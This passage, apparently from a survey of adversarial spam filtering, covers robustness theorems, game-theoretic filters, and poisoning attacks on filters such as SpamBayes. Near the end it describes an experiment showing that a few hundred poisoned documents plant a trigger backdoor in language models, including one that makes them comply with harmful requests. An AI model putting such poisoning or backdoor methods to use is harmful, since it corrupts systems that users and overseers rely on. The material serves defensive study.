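Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019) for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, assuming that the density of each class has no very sharp peaks. If the classifier assigns at most half of the space to a class, most examples of that class are either already misclassified or would be classified differently after a small change.

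None of these results rules out a perfect filter. The argument by Mahloujifar and colleagues assumes that the classifier makes some errors, and a perfect filter makes none. A follow-up, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics* (2021), describes the limit as the greatest robustness that any *imperfect* classifier can achieve. The other two results cover a perfect classifier, but they show only that small changes can alter its verdict, and the verdict should change if a small change turns spam into a message the reader wants.

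The theorems could still be bad news for a filter that is merely very good, if email met their conditions. It meets them poorly:

- Words don't vary independently, and a random selection from the dictionary isn't an email.
- Spam isn't spread smoothly over the space of possible messages. A campaign produces huge numbers of near-copies of one template, which is the kind of sharp peak that Shafahi and colleagues had to exclude.
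- The distances that the theorems call small may be large for a spammer. Changing 460 words affects only 2% of the dictionary, but many emails don't contain 460 different words. A sender who changed that many could replace his whole advertisement.

The last point also shows that the geometry explains little about evasion in practice. Lowd and Meek's search got past their naive Bayes filter with a median of 23 changes, a twentieth of the number the formula guarantees. Their filter was vulnerable because of how it added up evidence, and a better filter might not be.

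Researchers who measured concentration in real data found the same pattern for images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a method for estimating concentration from samples and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are easy to fool. They wrote that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope" of finding more robust classifiers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reviews this work and goes further, stating that concentration explains only a small portion of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

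*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that if a classifier resists all small changes to its inputs, most of the data in at least one class must lie in a region of very small volume. (The paper calls this "concentration" too, although it is almost the opposite of the data being spread out over the whole space.) Email probably meets this condition, since nearly all combinations of 23,000 words are gibberish that nobody would send. The obstacle that would defeat every filter if mail filled the space evenly is therefore probably absent, though this doesn't guarantee that a robust filter exists.

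### What no program can decide

Some questions have a right answer in every case, but no program can always find it. The best-known example in computer security comes from Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1984), the first formal study of computer viruses. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

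The proof assumes that such a detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Call the detector D. It takes any program as its input and always stops with the right answer.
2. Write a program V that contains a copy of D and uses it to examine V itself.
3. If D reports that V is a virus, V does nothing. If D reports that V is harmless, V infects other programs.
4. In the first case V never spreads, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong. In the second case V is a virus, and D was wrong again.

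Henry Gordon Rice had proved a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No program can decide in every case whether another program has such a property. The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose, for example, that someone had a detector for programs that print an advertisement. To find out whether a program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then prints an advertisement. The new program prints an advertisement if and only if P stops, so the detector would solve Turing's problem.

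These theorems matter for email that carries code. An attachment can be a program, and a message can contain a script that assembles its text on the reader's computer, a trick POPFile had no good way to counter. If "spam" includes any message whose code will eventually do something unwanted, then no filter can be right about every possible message. A provider can still avoid delivering malicious programs by refusing all programs, or all those it can't prove harmless, but it will then block some legitimate ones. It can also run a program for a minute, but that shows only what the program does in that minute under those conditions.

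Links present a more practical version of the difficulty. The page behind a link comes from a program on somebody else's computer, which the filter can't inspect. Its owner can show a harmless page to the provider's scanner and an advertisement to the reader, or change the page an hour after the message arrives. In the second case, more computation wouldn't help, because the fact the filter needs doesn't exist yet when it checks the message.

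The words of a message are different, because a text of limited length doesn't compute anything. There are finitely many messages of up to 1,000 characters, and for any reader with settled opinions there is a complete list of the ones that are spam. A program that looked up each message in this list would be a perfect filter for these messages, so Rice's theorem can't rule one out. The list would be absurdly long, since with 95 printable characters the number of possible messages has 1,978 digits, and nobody knows the right entries. A good rule might get round both problems.

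A program could answer some questions in principle, but not in any reasonable time. Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate all harmful inputs from harmless ones. The sender of an ordinary advertisement has less room to hide its content this way, because a person skimming an inbox has to understand the offer without decoding it.

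## Can a filter that anticipates the sender do better?

Most of the filters that researchers have evaded learned from old mail as though senders would never react to them. A designer can instead predict how senders will react and train the filter for the mail they will send then. Researchers model this as a game in which the designer chooses a filter and the sender chooses a disguise. The designer loses a little when spam gets through and a lot when the filter blocks legitimate mail. The sender gains from each delivered message and loses something with each change he makes to it.

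The best choice for the sender and for the filter's designer depends on who moves first. A sender who can test the filter before he writes moves second. If he must write knowing nothing about the current filter, he and the designer effectively move at the same time. If the designer retrains the filter after studying a new disguise, the sender has moved first. All three situations occur with email, so no single model covers them all.

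### Looking for the message behind the disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied one exchange between a filter's designer and a sender. The designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter. A sender who knows everything about it finds the disguise that takes the least effort, and the designer builds a second filter to catch that disguise.

Suppose the sender's message scores 5 above the threshold. One change lowers the score by 5 and costs 4, another lowers it by 3 and costs 2, and a third lowers it by 2 and costs 2.5. The second change costs the least per point, but it isn't enough by itself, and adding the third brings the cost to 4.5, while the first change alone is enough and costs 4. Finding the cheapest combination that works is NP-hard in general, but rounding the scores lets the sender quickly find one as close to the cheapest as he needs.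 If even the cheapest combination costs more than delivery is worth, he sends the message unchanged.

The second filter has to estimate how likely spam is to look like a given message. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages whose easiest disguise would be that message. Suppose that, out of every million messages of each kind, 20 ham messages and 1 undisguised spam message look like this. An ordinary filter would calculate odds of 20 to 1 that the message is ham and deliver it. But if another 400 spam messages per million would look like this once disguised, the odds are about 20 to 1 that it is spam.

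Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list received. Their sender could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. They set the penalty for blocking ham at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam. The table gives the number of missed spam messages, then the number of blocked ham messages.

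| Disguise | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Second filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Second filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 2 | – | 165 / 1 | – |
| Added words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 | 481 / 1 | 164 / 0 |
| Added characters | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 | 477 / 1 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 | 414 / 1 | 229 / 0 |

When the sender added words to the spam, all of it got past the ordinary filter. The filter that anticipated this missed no more spam than the ordinary filter had missed before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. But the test was easy, because the sender used exactly the disguise that the designer had planned for. The legitimate mail also came from a linguistics list, and such mail is unusually easy to tell from advertising.

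False positives fell because the filter is built on the assumption that a spammer who can disguise a message will do so. It therefore treats a message that looks like plain, easily disguised spam as legitimate. This let through a few more legitimate messages in the test, but a spammer who knew about the rule could send his advertisement undisguised. Running the ordinary filter alongside this one would stop him, but it would also bring back the false positives.

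Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, retraining the filter each time on the latest disguised mail. The sender and the filter never settled on fixed strategies. Once the sender used a set of good words, they became common in spam and the retrained filter stopped counting them as good. The sender then switched to other words, the first set disappeared from spam, and the next filter counted those words as good again. The filter's performance therefore alternated between two levels, though it was always better than that of ordinary naive Bayes.

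### When the filter moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. The first player's best strategy is the one that gives them the best result after the other has responded. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied this model to spam, with the filter moving first.

In the simplest version of Brückner and Scheffer's model, the sender's best response to a linear filter lowers every message's score by the same amount, κ, which is larger when messages are easier to change. An ordinary support vector machine, a common method for training linear filters, is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and ham a score of at most −1. Brückner and Scheffer showed that the designer should instead aim for at least 1 + κ for spam and at most −1 + κ for ham. If κ is 0.4, the targets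 are 1.4 and −0.6. Spam must then be changed more to get through, but ham is closer to the threshold, so fewer suspicious words are enough to get a legitimate message blocked.

Brückner and Scheffer tested several versions of their filter on four collections of email, the largest of which came from a commercial provider and covered 2007 to 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones in date order. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter blocks with the share of blocked messages that are spam. A more elaborate version was significantly better than logistic regression in 57 of 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5.

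These results are better evidence of how well filters work over time than of how well they resist attack, because no spammer in the collections had seen the filters under test. The lead also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, and a large provider trains on far more. Since the F-measure combines both kinds of error, the published results don't show whether the filter with the higher score also blocked more ham.

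*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar game in which honest senders can also respond to the filter. Suppose the filter accepts mail from anyone whose reputation score reaches a threshold. Raising the score costs 1 per point, and delivery is worth 2. Honest senders start with more than 5 points and spammers with fewer. If the threshold is 5, every spammer with more than 3 points will pay to reach it. If it is 7, reaching it would cost any spammer more than delivery is worth, but honest senders below it will still pay, so the filter makes no mistakes.

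However, honest senders with 5 to 7 points now have to improve their scores to reach their readers. A company that sends newsletters might do so, but someone writing to a friend probably doesn't know that the threshold exists, so the filter will block the message. The model also treats blocking a ham message as no worse than missing a spam message, but in email it usually is worse.

Hardt and colleagues proved that designers can efficiently get as close as they like to the best possible accuracy if costs are "separable". A separable cost is one value for the final state minus another for the starting state, or zero if the result is negative. Reputation in the example is separable, but the number of edits isn't, because a separable cost cannot be positive both for adding a word and for removing it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) called the condition strong and somewhat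 unrealistic. For costs in general, even closely approximating the best filter is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers a more modest goal, a classifier that the designer cannot improve by changing how it classifies any single data point.

However, the method doesn't need to know exactly how much each change to a message hurts a spammer. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link or a phone number would hurt a spammer ten times as much as adding words, then simulated spammers for whom these values were somewhat different. Their classifier still beat a support vector machine once spammers changed their reviews even a little to evade detection.

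### When neither side sees the other's move

If both players choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives conditions under which a spam game has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because players who choose strategies from different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. In the paper's model, a single equilibrium is guaranteed if the sender is penalized heavily enough for changing messages and the designer keeps the filter's weights small enough.

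Their experiment also measured how much performance a filter loses by preparing for disguised mail. They compared ordinary logistic regression with a version trained for the equilibrium, first on undisguised mail and then on mail disguised in the way the equilibrium predicts. The figures are F-measures, where 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Ordinary, undisguised | Nash, undisguised | Ordinary, disguised | Nash, disguised |
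|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Public test collection | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter gained 0.013 when senders used the disguise and lost 0.033 when they didn't, so it would be the better choice overall only if senders used the disguise more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold was about 15%. A designer can't easily tell which case applies. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate from recent mail how burdensome changes were for senders, but this setting made almost no difference to results on that mail, so they had to choose a value that worked reasonably well in general.

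Another weakness of the Nash filter, which Brückner and Scheffer had pointed out, is that its guarantee no longer holds if the sender can probe the filter before writing. In their tests, though, the Stackelberg filter did only slightly better than a Nash filter, with 16 significant wins and 14 losses.

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, modeled filtering as a game in which the sender moves first, and worked out how it would end. They used simulated messages with six numerical features. When blocking a good message counted as ten times as bad as passing a bad one, the ratio Graham had suggested for email, the best filter let through about 61% of undisguised bad messages. If the sender could disguise them without reducing his profit, it let through 98%, because blocking the disguised messages would have blocked too many good ones. The designer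 then did best by delivering almost everything. When disguises did reduce the sender's profit, he gained very little by using them.

The filter in this simulation was poor even before the attack, so the percentages don't apply to email. But how hard a feature is for the sender to change probably matters there too. Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that designers should choose features by how well they would work at the end of the game. This favours features that are hard for a sender to change, such as his network address, over the words of the message.

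### Making disguises longer

Designers have also tried simpler defences that don't involve solving a game. One is to spread a filter's weight over many words, so that changing a few has little effect. Lowd and Meek found that shrinking the largest weights in their maximum entropy filter forced senders to use 60% to 100% more words. Senders can respond by making the extra changes.

Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed measuring a filter's security by how evenly it spreads weight across words, from 0 if one word has all the weight to 1 if every word has the same weight. However, in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) trained 200 linear filters and found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of changes needed to evade them. They suggested that this was because the measure doesn't account for the mail being filtered. If two filters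 have equally even weights, but a typical spam message scores 2 above the threshold in one and 10 above it in the other, the first will be much easier to evade.

Zhang and colleagues chose a filter's words with attacks in mind. Designers often cut the vocabulary to save computing time, keeping the words that give the best accuracy, but a smaller vocabulary can let the sender evade the filter by changing fewer words. Zhang and colleagues built their word list one word at a time. At each step they simulated attacks on the candidate filters and added the word that gave the best combination of accuracy and number of changes needed for evasion.

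They tested this on a public collection of about 75,000 emails, starting from 500 words and setting each filter to block 1% of ham. Without an attack, their filters caught about as much spam as filters with conventionally chosen words, and under attack they always caught significantly more. But a sender who knew which words the real filter used could train his own copy on just 500 messages, then evade the real one almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

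Another approach is to train the filter on spam that the designer has disguised. Brückner and colleagues built one of the filters in their comparison on the assumption that the sender would delete the 25 words whose removal would harm it most. This filter did worse than an ordinary support vector machine, with 20 significant wins and 30 losses. A version that Brückner and Scheffer had tested, in which the sender could weaken words instead of deleting them, won 64 times and lost twice. The benefit evidently depends on which disguise the designer imagines. A sender who knows that the filter was trained only on deletions can add good words instead. Lowd and Meek's retraining had the same limitation.

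A designer can also make the verdict partly random, for instance by choosing at random between two accurate filters. Suppose a spam message scores 4 above the threshold in both, and each filter subtracts 1 for every one of its own good words. If the sender adds four of one filter's good words, half of his copies get through, and if he adds four from each, they all do. If the provider instead averaged the two scores, each word would subtract only 0.5, and no copies would get through until he had added eight.

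In this example, choosing a filter at random works worse than averaging the filters if the sender can add only four words. Random choice works better if he can add eight words but can find the good words of only one filter, because those eight would beat the average every time but the random choice only half the time. A bulk sender may be satisfied with that, since five million of his ten million messages would still get through.

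### Reacting instead of planning

All of these defences require the designer to guess what senders will do. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, recommended guessing systematically, by simulating likely attacks before deploying a filter. They expected this to slow the arms race rather than end it, because each new step would take the attacker more time and skill.

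*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a defender who only reacts to attacks can sometimes do nearly as well as one who anticipates them. In the paper's model, a company divides a fixed security budget among the routes into its systems. Spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After each attack, the company moves some of its budget towards the route the attacker used, while still taking earlier attacks into account. It doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, or that a route exists before someone uses it.

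Barth and colleagues compared this company with one that knows everything in advance but must choose a single plan and keep to it. If there are E routes and T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reacting company is higher by at most

B·√(ln E / 2T) + B·(ln E + r)/T

where r depends on how hard the routes are to defend, and is 1 in the simplest case. With 100 routes, the difference is at most 5.4% of the budget after 1,000 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. The reacting company can also do much better than one that plans with poor information. If only one of 100 equally exposed targets is valuable and the planner doesn't know which, it has to spread its budget evenly. The attacker's return is then 100 times what it would be if the planner knew.

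The result assumes that no single attack can be disastrous and that the defender can move its budget freely. Ordinary advertising spam fits these conditions fairly well, since one missed message does little harm and the filter is easy to retrain. Messages that trick employees into wiring money to a criminal don't fit, because a single one can be disastrous. The defender also has to see each attack, but a mail provider may never learn of missed spam that nobody reports. And nearly matching the best fixed plan is of little use if every fixed plan works badly.

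Barth and colleagues warned against overreacting to the latest attack, and advised defenders to remember older attacks but give them less weight. The endless alternation that Dalvi and colleagues observed illustrates the problem, because each new filter was trained only on the latest round and no longer accounted for the good words of the round before. Training on earlier rounds as well would probably have dampened the alternation. But any filter that keeps learning from incoming mail also lets senders influence what it learns.

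### Letting the filter abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee against any kind of disguise by letting the classifier abstain. The classifier learns from labelled examples, which for email would be old messages marked as spam or legitimate. It then takes a batch of new, unlabelled messages and searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on the old mail but disagrees on many of the new messages. It abstains on the messages where the two disagree, because the old mail is consistent with either label. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees on many of the remaining messages.

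The guarantee limits the share of new messages that the classifier gets wrong without abstaining, and the share of ordinary mail, similar to its training mail, on which it abstains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both shares are at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training messages (and of new ones) and d measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For a linear filter, d is one more than the number of features. With Lowd and Meek's 23,000 dictionary words as features, getting both shares down to 1% would take at least 230 million messages, which only a very large provider could supply.

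The limits hold even if the sender knows the whole method and has unlimited computing power. They are consistent with the evasion theorems, which concern filters that must either block or deliver every message. But they assume that some classifier of the chosen type would label every message correctly, old and new. No shared filter can label a newsletter correctly for everyone when readers disagree about whether it is spam.

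For email, abstaining could mean putting a message in a separate folder, as SpamBayes did with mail it was unsure about, or delivering it with a warning. A spammer who knows this can still fill the folder with strange messages, which the recipient has to search for ham. The limit on abstentions covers only ham that resembles earlier ham, so the first letter from a new employer or a foreign hospital could easily end up in the folder. If the provider instead delivers everything the filter is unsure about, the disguised spam reaches the inbox.

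## If the filter keeps learning, can senders teach it the wrong lesson?

Spammers write much of the mail that a filter retrains on, so they can poison its training data. For example, a spammer can send spam padded with ordinary words and let the filter block it. If the filter then trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, it learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them.

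*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes. It restricted the attacker in two ways. He could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always learned his messages as spam. He doesn't need access to the victim's computer, because an organization that retrains every week on all its incoming mail will include his messages. A user who labels mail by hand will correctly mark them as spam.

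The attacker in these experiments wanted to cause false positives. Users who keep losing real mail have to search the spam folder or switch the filter off, and they see more spam either way.

### Why a few messages are enough

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). If p is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and q is the share of ham messages that do, the raw score is p/(p + q). The filter then pulls this towards a neutral value, in case it has seen the word only a few times. If the neutral value is 0.5 and counts as much as one message, a word that occurs in n training messages scores

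f = (0.5 + n · p/(p + q)) / (n + 1)

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all three of these words:

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Less rare | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Common | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

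The common word's score hardly changes, because 500 spam messages already contained it. The rare word goes from strong evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam, because the attack messages outnumber the ham messages that contain it by ten to one. The attacker only has to outnumber the messages that contain a particular word, not the whole mail collection. Colleagues' names, product names and technical terms are often rare, and they are also some of the best evidence that a message is legitimate.

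SpamBayes classifies each message using at most 150 words, the ones with the most extreme scores, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. After the attack, many words that were the strongest evidence that a message was legitimate become evidence that it is spam. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of the others, so the best attack includes as many words as possible.

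### Sending the whole dictionary

Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. One version used all 98,568 words of an English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of USENET posts, including slang and common misspellings. The training and test mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the Enron emails with spam added. When the attacker controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the USENET version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

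Barreno and colleagues later ran the attacks on training sets of about 1,000 messages, so 1% was only about ten messages. The table shows how SpamBayes then classified ham.

| Words in the attack messages | Ham classified as ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| USENET words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word the victim might receive | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

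The last row is a theoretical worst case, since no real attacker could list every such word. But even an attack using the plain dictionary would make the filter useless to most people.

Attack messages that make up 1% of the messages make up much more than 1% of the text, though. In the larger training set, 204 USENET attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. Justin Mason, the creator of SpamAssassin, raised this point on the SpamBayes mailing list and, in *interesting paper* (2008), suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000 words, an attacker with 90,000 words to spread would need at least 90 times as many messages. Mason also pointed out that someone had published a very similar attack in 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it since.

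### Blocking one expected message

A limit on words doesn't help against an attacker who wants to stop one particular message. Suppose a contractor knows that a competitor is about to send the victim a bid. He sends the victim spam containing the competitor's name, its products and the names of its staff. Once the filter has learned from this spam, it may block the bid. Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack.

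The test targeted 20 legitimate messages, with 5,000 training messages and 300 attack messages. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a target changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets. When the attacker sent 100 attack messages and guessed half the words, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. The spam scores of the guessed words rose, and those of the words he missed fell by a much smaller amount.

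Messages that follow a template are especially easy to target. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to suppress the invitations sent by Helios, an online voting system. The invitation contains the password needed to vote, and Helios doesn't follow up when someone fails to vote. Jonker and colleagues wrote 50 attack messages that alternated words from the Helios template with typical spam words. Each was 115 words long, about the same as a real invitation.

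They fed these to Bogofilter, a free filter that uses much the same learning method as SpamBayes. If the voter marked every attack message as spam, fewer than 50 were sometimes enough to give a genuine Helios email a spam probability above 99%, Bogofilter's default threshold for blocking. The voter wouldn't have to do anything if Bogofilter were set to train on its own classifications, which is optional.

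Jonker and colleagues didn't try the attack on Gmail because many users share its filter, and they feared that even a crude experiment might teach it to block invitations to real elections. They pointed out that an attacker could open an account with a popular provider, send the attack messages to himself and report them as spam. They didn't test whether a large provider's filter would learn from this.

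### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, it trains one small copy of itself with the message and another without it, and tests both on mail with known labels. If the message makes the results much worse, the filter doesn't learn from it.

In the first trial, each small copy trained on 20 messages and classified 50 others. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated the two perfectly.

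When Barreno and colleagues then tested RONI more thoroughly, it again rejected every dictionary attack message. It also rejected about 3% of harmless training mail, and the share of ham that SpamBayes classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. Oddly, the share of spam SpamBayes caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary spam confuses a filter the way attack messages do.

RONI worked much less well against focused attacks. These figures are for training sets of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them from the attacker:

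| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as ham, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI can measure only the damage to mail the filter already has. A focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the test mail may contain nothing like it. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages.

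RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments, although the code was not optimized. Barreno and colleagues warned that RONI might exclude the first examples of a new kind of spam from training because they look unlike earlier spam. The filter would then take longer to learn new disguises, and learning them is the main reason to retrain it.

The other defence in the 2008 paper adjusted the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both are above the old threshold. The filter trained on half of its mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. It then never classified ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail. Users would have had to sort most of their spam themselves.

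### Poisoning in small steps

An attacker who can't change a model much at once may be able to change it a little each time it retrains. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. The main experiments used network traffic, not email.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learns how traffic on a network normally varies and raises an alarm when traffic departs from that pattern. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. He first sends irregular bursts of extra traffic along the same route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

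On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector normally missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% if the attacker increased traffic on the route by an average of 10% for one week, and half if the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week for three weeks. In these experiments, the detector retrained every week after discarding any traffic it had flagged. The gradual attack still works because the detector has already trained on the previous week's extra traffic, which makes the next increase look normal.

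A year later, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, built a detector that the attacker could influence much less. It measured variation using a method based on medians, because a few extreme values barely move a median but can shift an average a long way. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* analysed a related kind of detector mathematically. Poisoning worked well against it when the attacker was unrestricted, but became arbitrarily difficult under suitable constraints, such as a limit on how much of the traffic the attacker controlled.

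These results don't carry over directly to email, where the filter learns from labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail. The closest parallel is a filter that trains on its own classifications, as Bogofilter can. If a spammer gets a mildly suspicious message delivered, the filter will learn it as legitimate, and a slightly more suspicious one may then get through. A single "spam" label from a reader would work against him, so he has a reason to control the labels too.

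### False reports from readers

Labels are the part of the training data that spammers are known to have attacked. Large webmail providers train their filters on users' "spam" and "not spam" reports, and anyone with an account can submit these reports.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued an alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). An associate had argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. The alleged spammer was believed to have created those users' accounts himself.

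Spammers also used networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, according to *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. These votes let the computers that sent the spam keep sending for longer. The paper's clustering method flagged 1.1 million accounts as probably compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

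Gmail has faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who fought abuse at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns like this between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't say how much spam the campaigns got through, so they are good evidence that spammers try to poison filters, but not that the poisoning works.

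He advised providers not to give too much weight to the errors that users report. A provider can limit how many reports it accepts from each user, or make each further report count for less. If each report counts half as much as the one before, a single account's reports can never count for more than two full reports. But these limits do little against someone who controls a million accounts, so the provider also has to judge which accounts are genuine.

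Bursztein also recommended two checks before a provider deploys a retrained filter. The provider can run the old and new filters on the same mail and compare the results. It can also require the new filter to correctly classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

Senders can also falsely report a competitor's legitimate messages as spam. Bursztein expected attackers to abuse any feedback system this way, so he advised providers to check whether reports are authentic and never penalize a sender without other evidence.

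### How much of the data must an attacker control?

In Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, the security company Kaspersky reported trying to poison one of its own commercial filters. The filter is a neural network that delays suspicious messages for a second check. It uses technical details such as the order of the header lines and the message's ID. Kaspersky's other filters automatically label its training data. The imagined attacker wanted to delay all mail from a rival company, so he sent blatant spam with headers that imitated the rival's.

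The filter rated the rival's real mail as very likely spam only once the fake messages made up about 5% of the training data. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would be 5 million fakes, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect.

Kaspersky then gave the fake messages an ID containing the date the retrained filter would go into use. The filter learned to classify the rival's mail from that day as suspicious, and the attack needed only 0.1% of the data. A hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular marker appears is called a backdoor.

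Neither attack affected the filter's measured accuracy, because the rival's mail made up so little of the total. Kaspersky had more success with a statistical test that compared the old and new filters' scores for legitimate mail. The test detected most of the attacks but missed one whose date was a year in the future. Running the old and new filters side by side would also miss that attack, because they would behave alike until that date.

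Work on language models suggests that an attacker may need even less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

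Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. This is closer to how a provider might turn a language model into a spam filter. The hidden rule made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues didn't test a spam filter, and Kaspersky didn't vary the size of its training set, so these experiments don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough to corrupt an email filter.

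Under the SpamBayes formula, an attacker who wants to turn an ordinary word into a sign of spam has to outweigh all the ham that contains it, and a larger mail collection usually contains more of that ham. But an invented word appears in no earlier mail, so if a spammer gets 20 messages containing it labelled as ham, its score will be 0.02 whether the filter has trained on ten thousand other messages or ten million. The spammer would probably need several such words to get an advertisement delivered, and would need false "not spam" reports to get the labels.

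## What do mail providers do beyond reading the text, and how much gets through?

A spammer can easily reword a message, but it is harder to get an internet address that has never sent spam, or a domain with years of legitimate mail behind it. Large mail providers therefore judge the sender as well as the text. They also compare each message with mail arriving for their other users, which a filter on one person's computer can't do.

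### Reputation

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes an early version of Gmail's system. For each source of mail, such as an address or a domain, Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail had come from it. The counts relied on the filter's own classifications and on users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Google used the counts to give each source a reputation score, and immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam.

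A domain's reputation can outweigh a message's text. Suppose the message's wording is 20 times as common in spam as in ham. If 90% of the domain's mail has been spam, the odds that the message is spam are 9 to 1 before the filter reads the text and 180 to 1 after. If only 1% of the domain's mail has been spam, the message is still more likely to be ham after the filter reads the same wording, by about 5 to 1.

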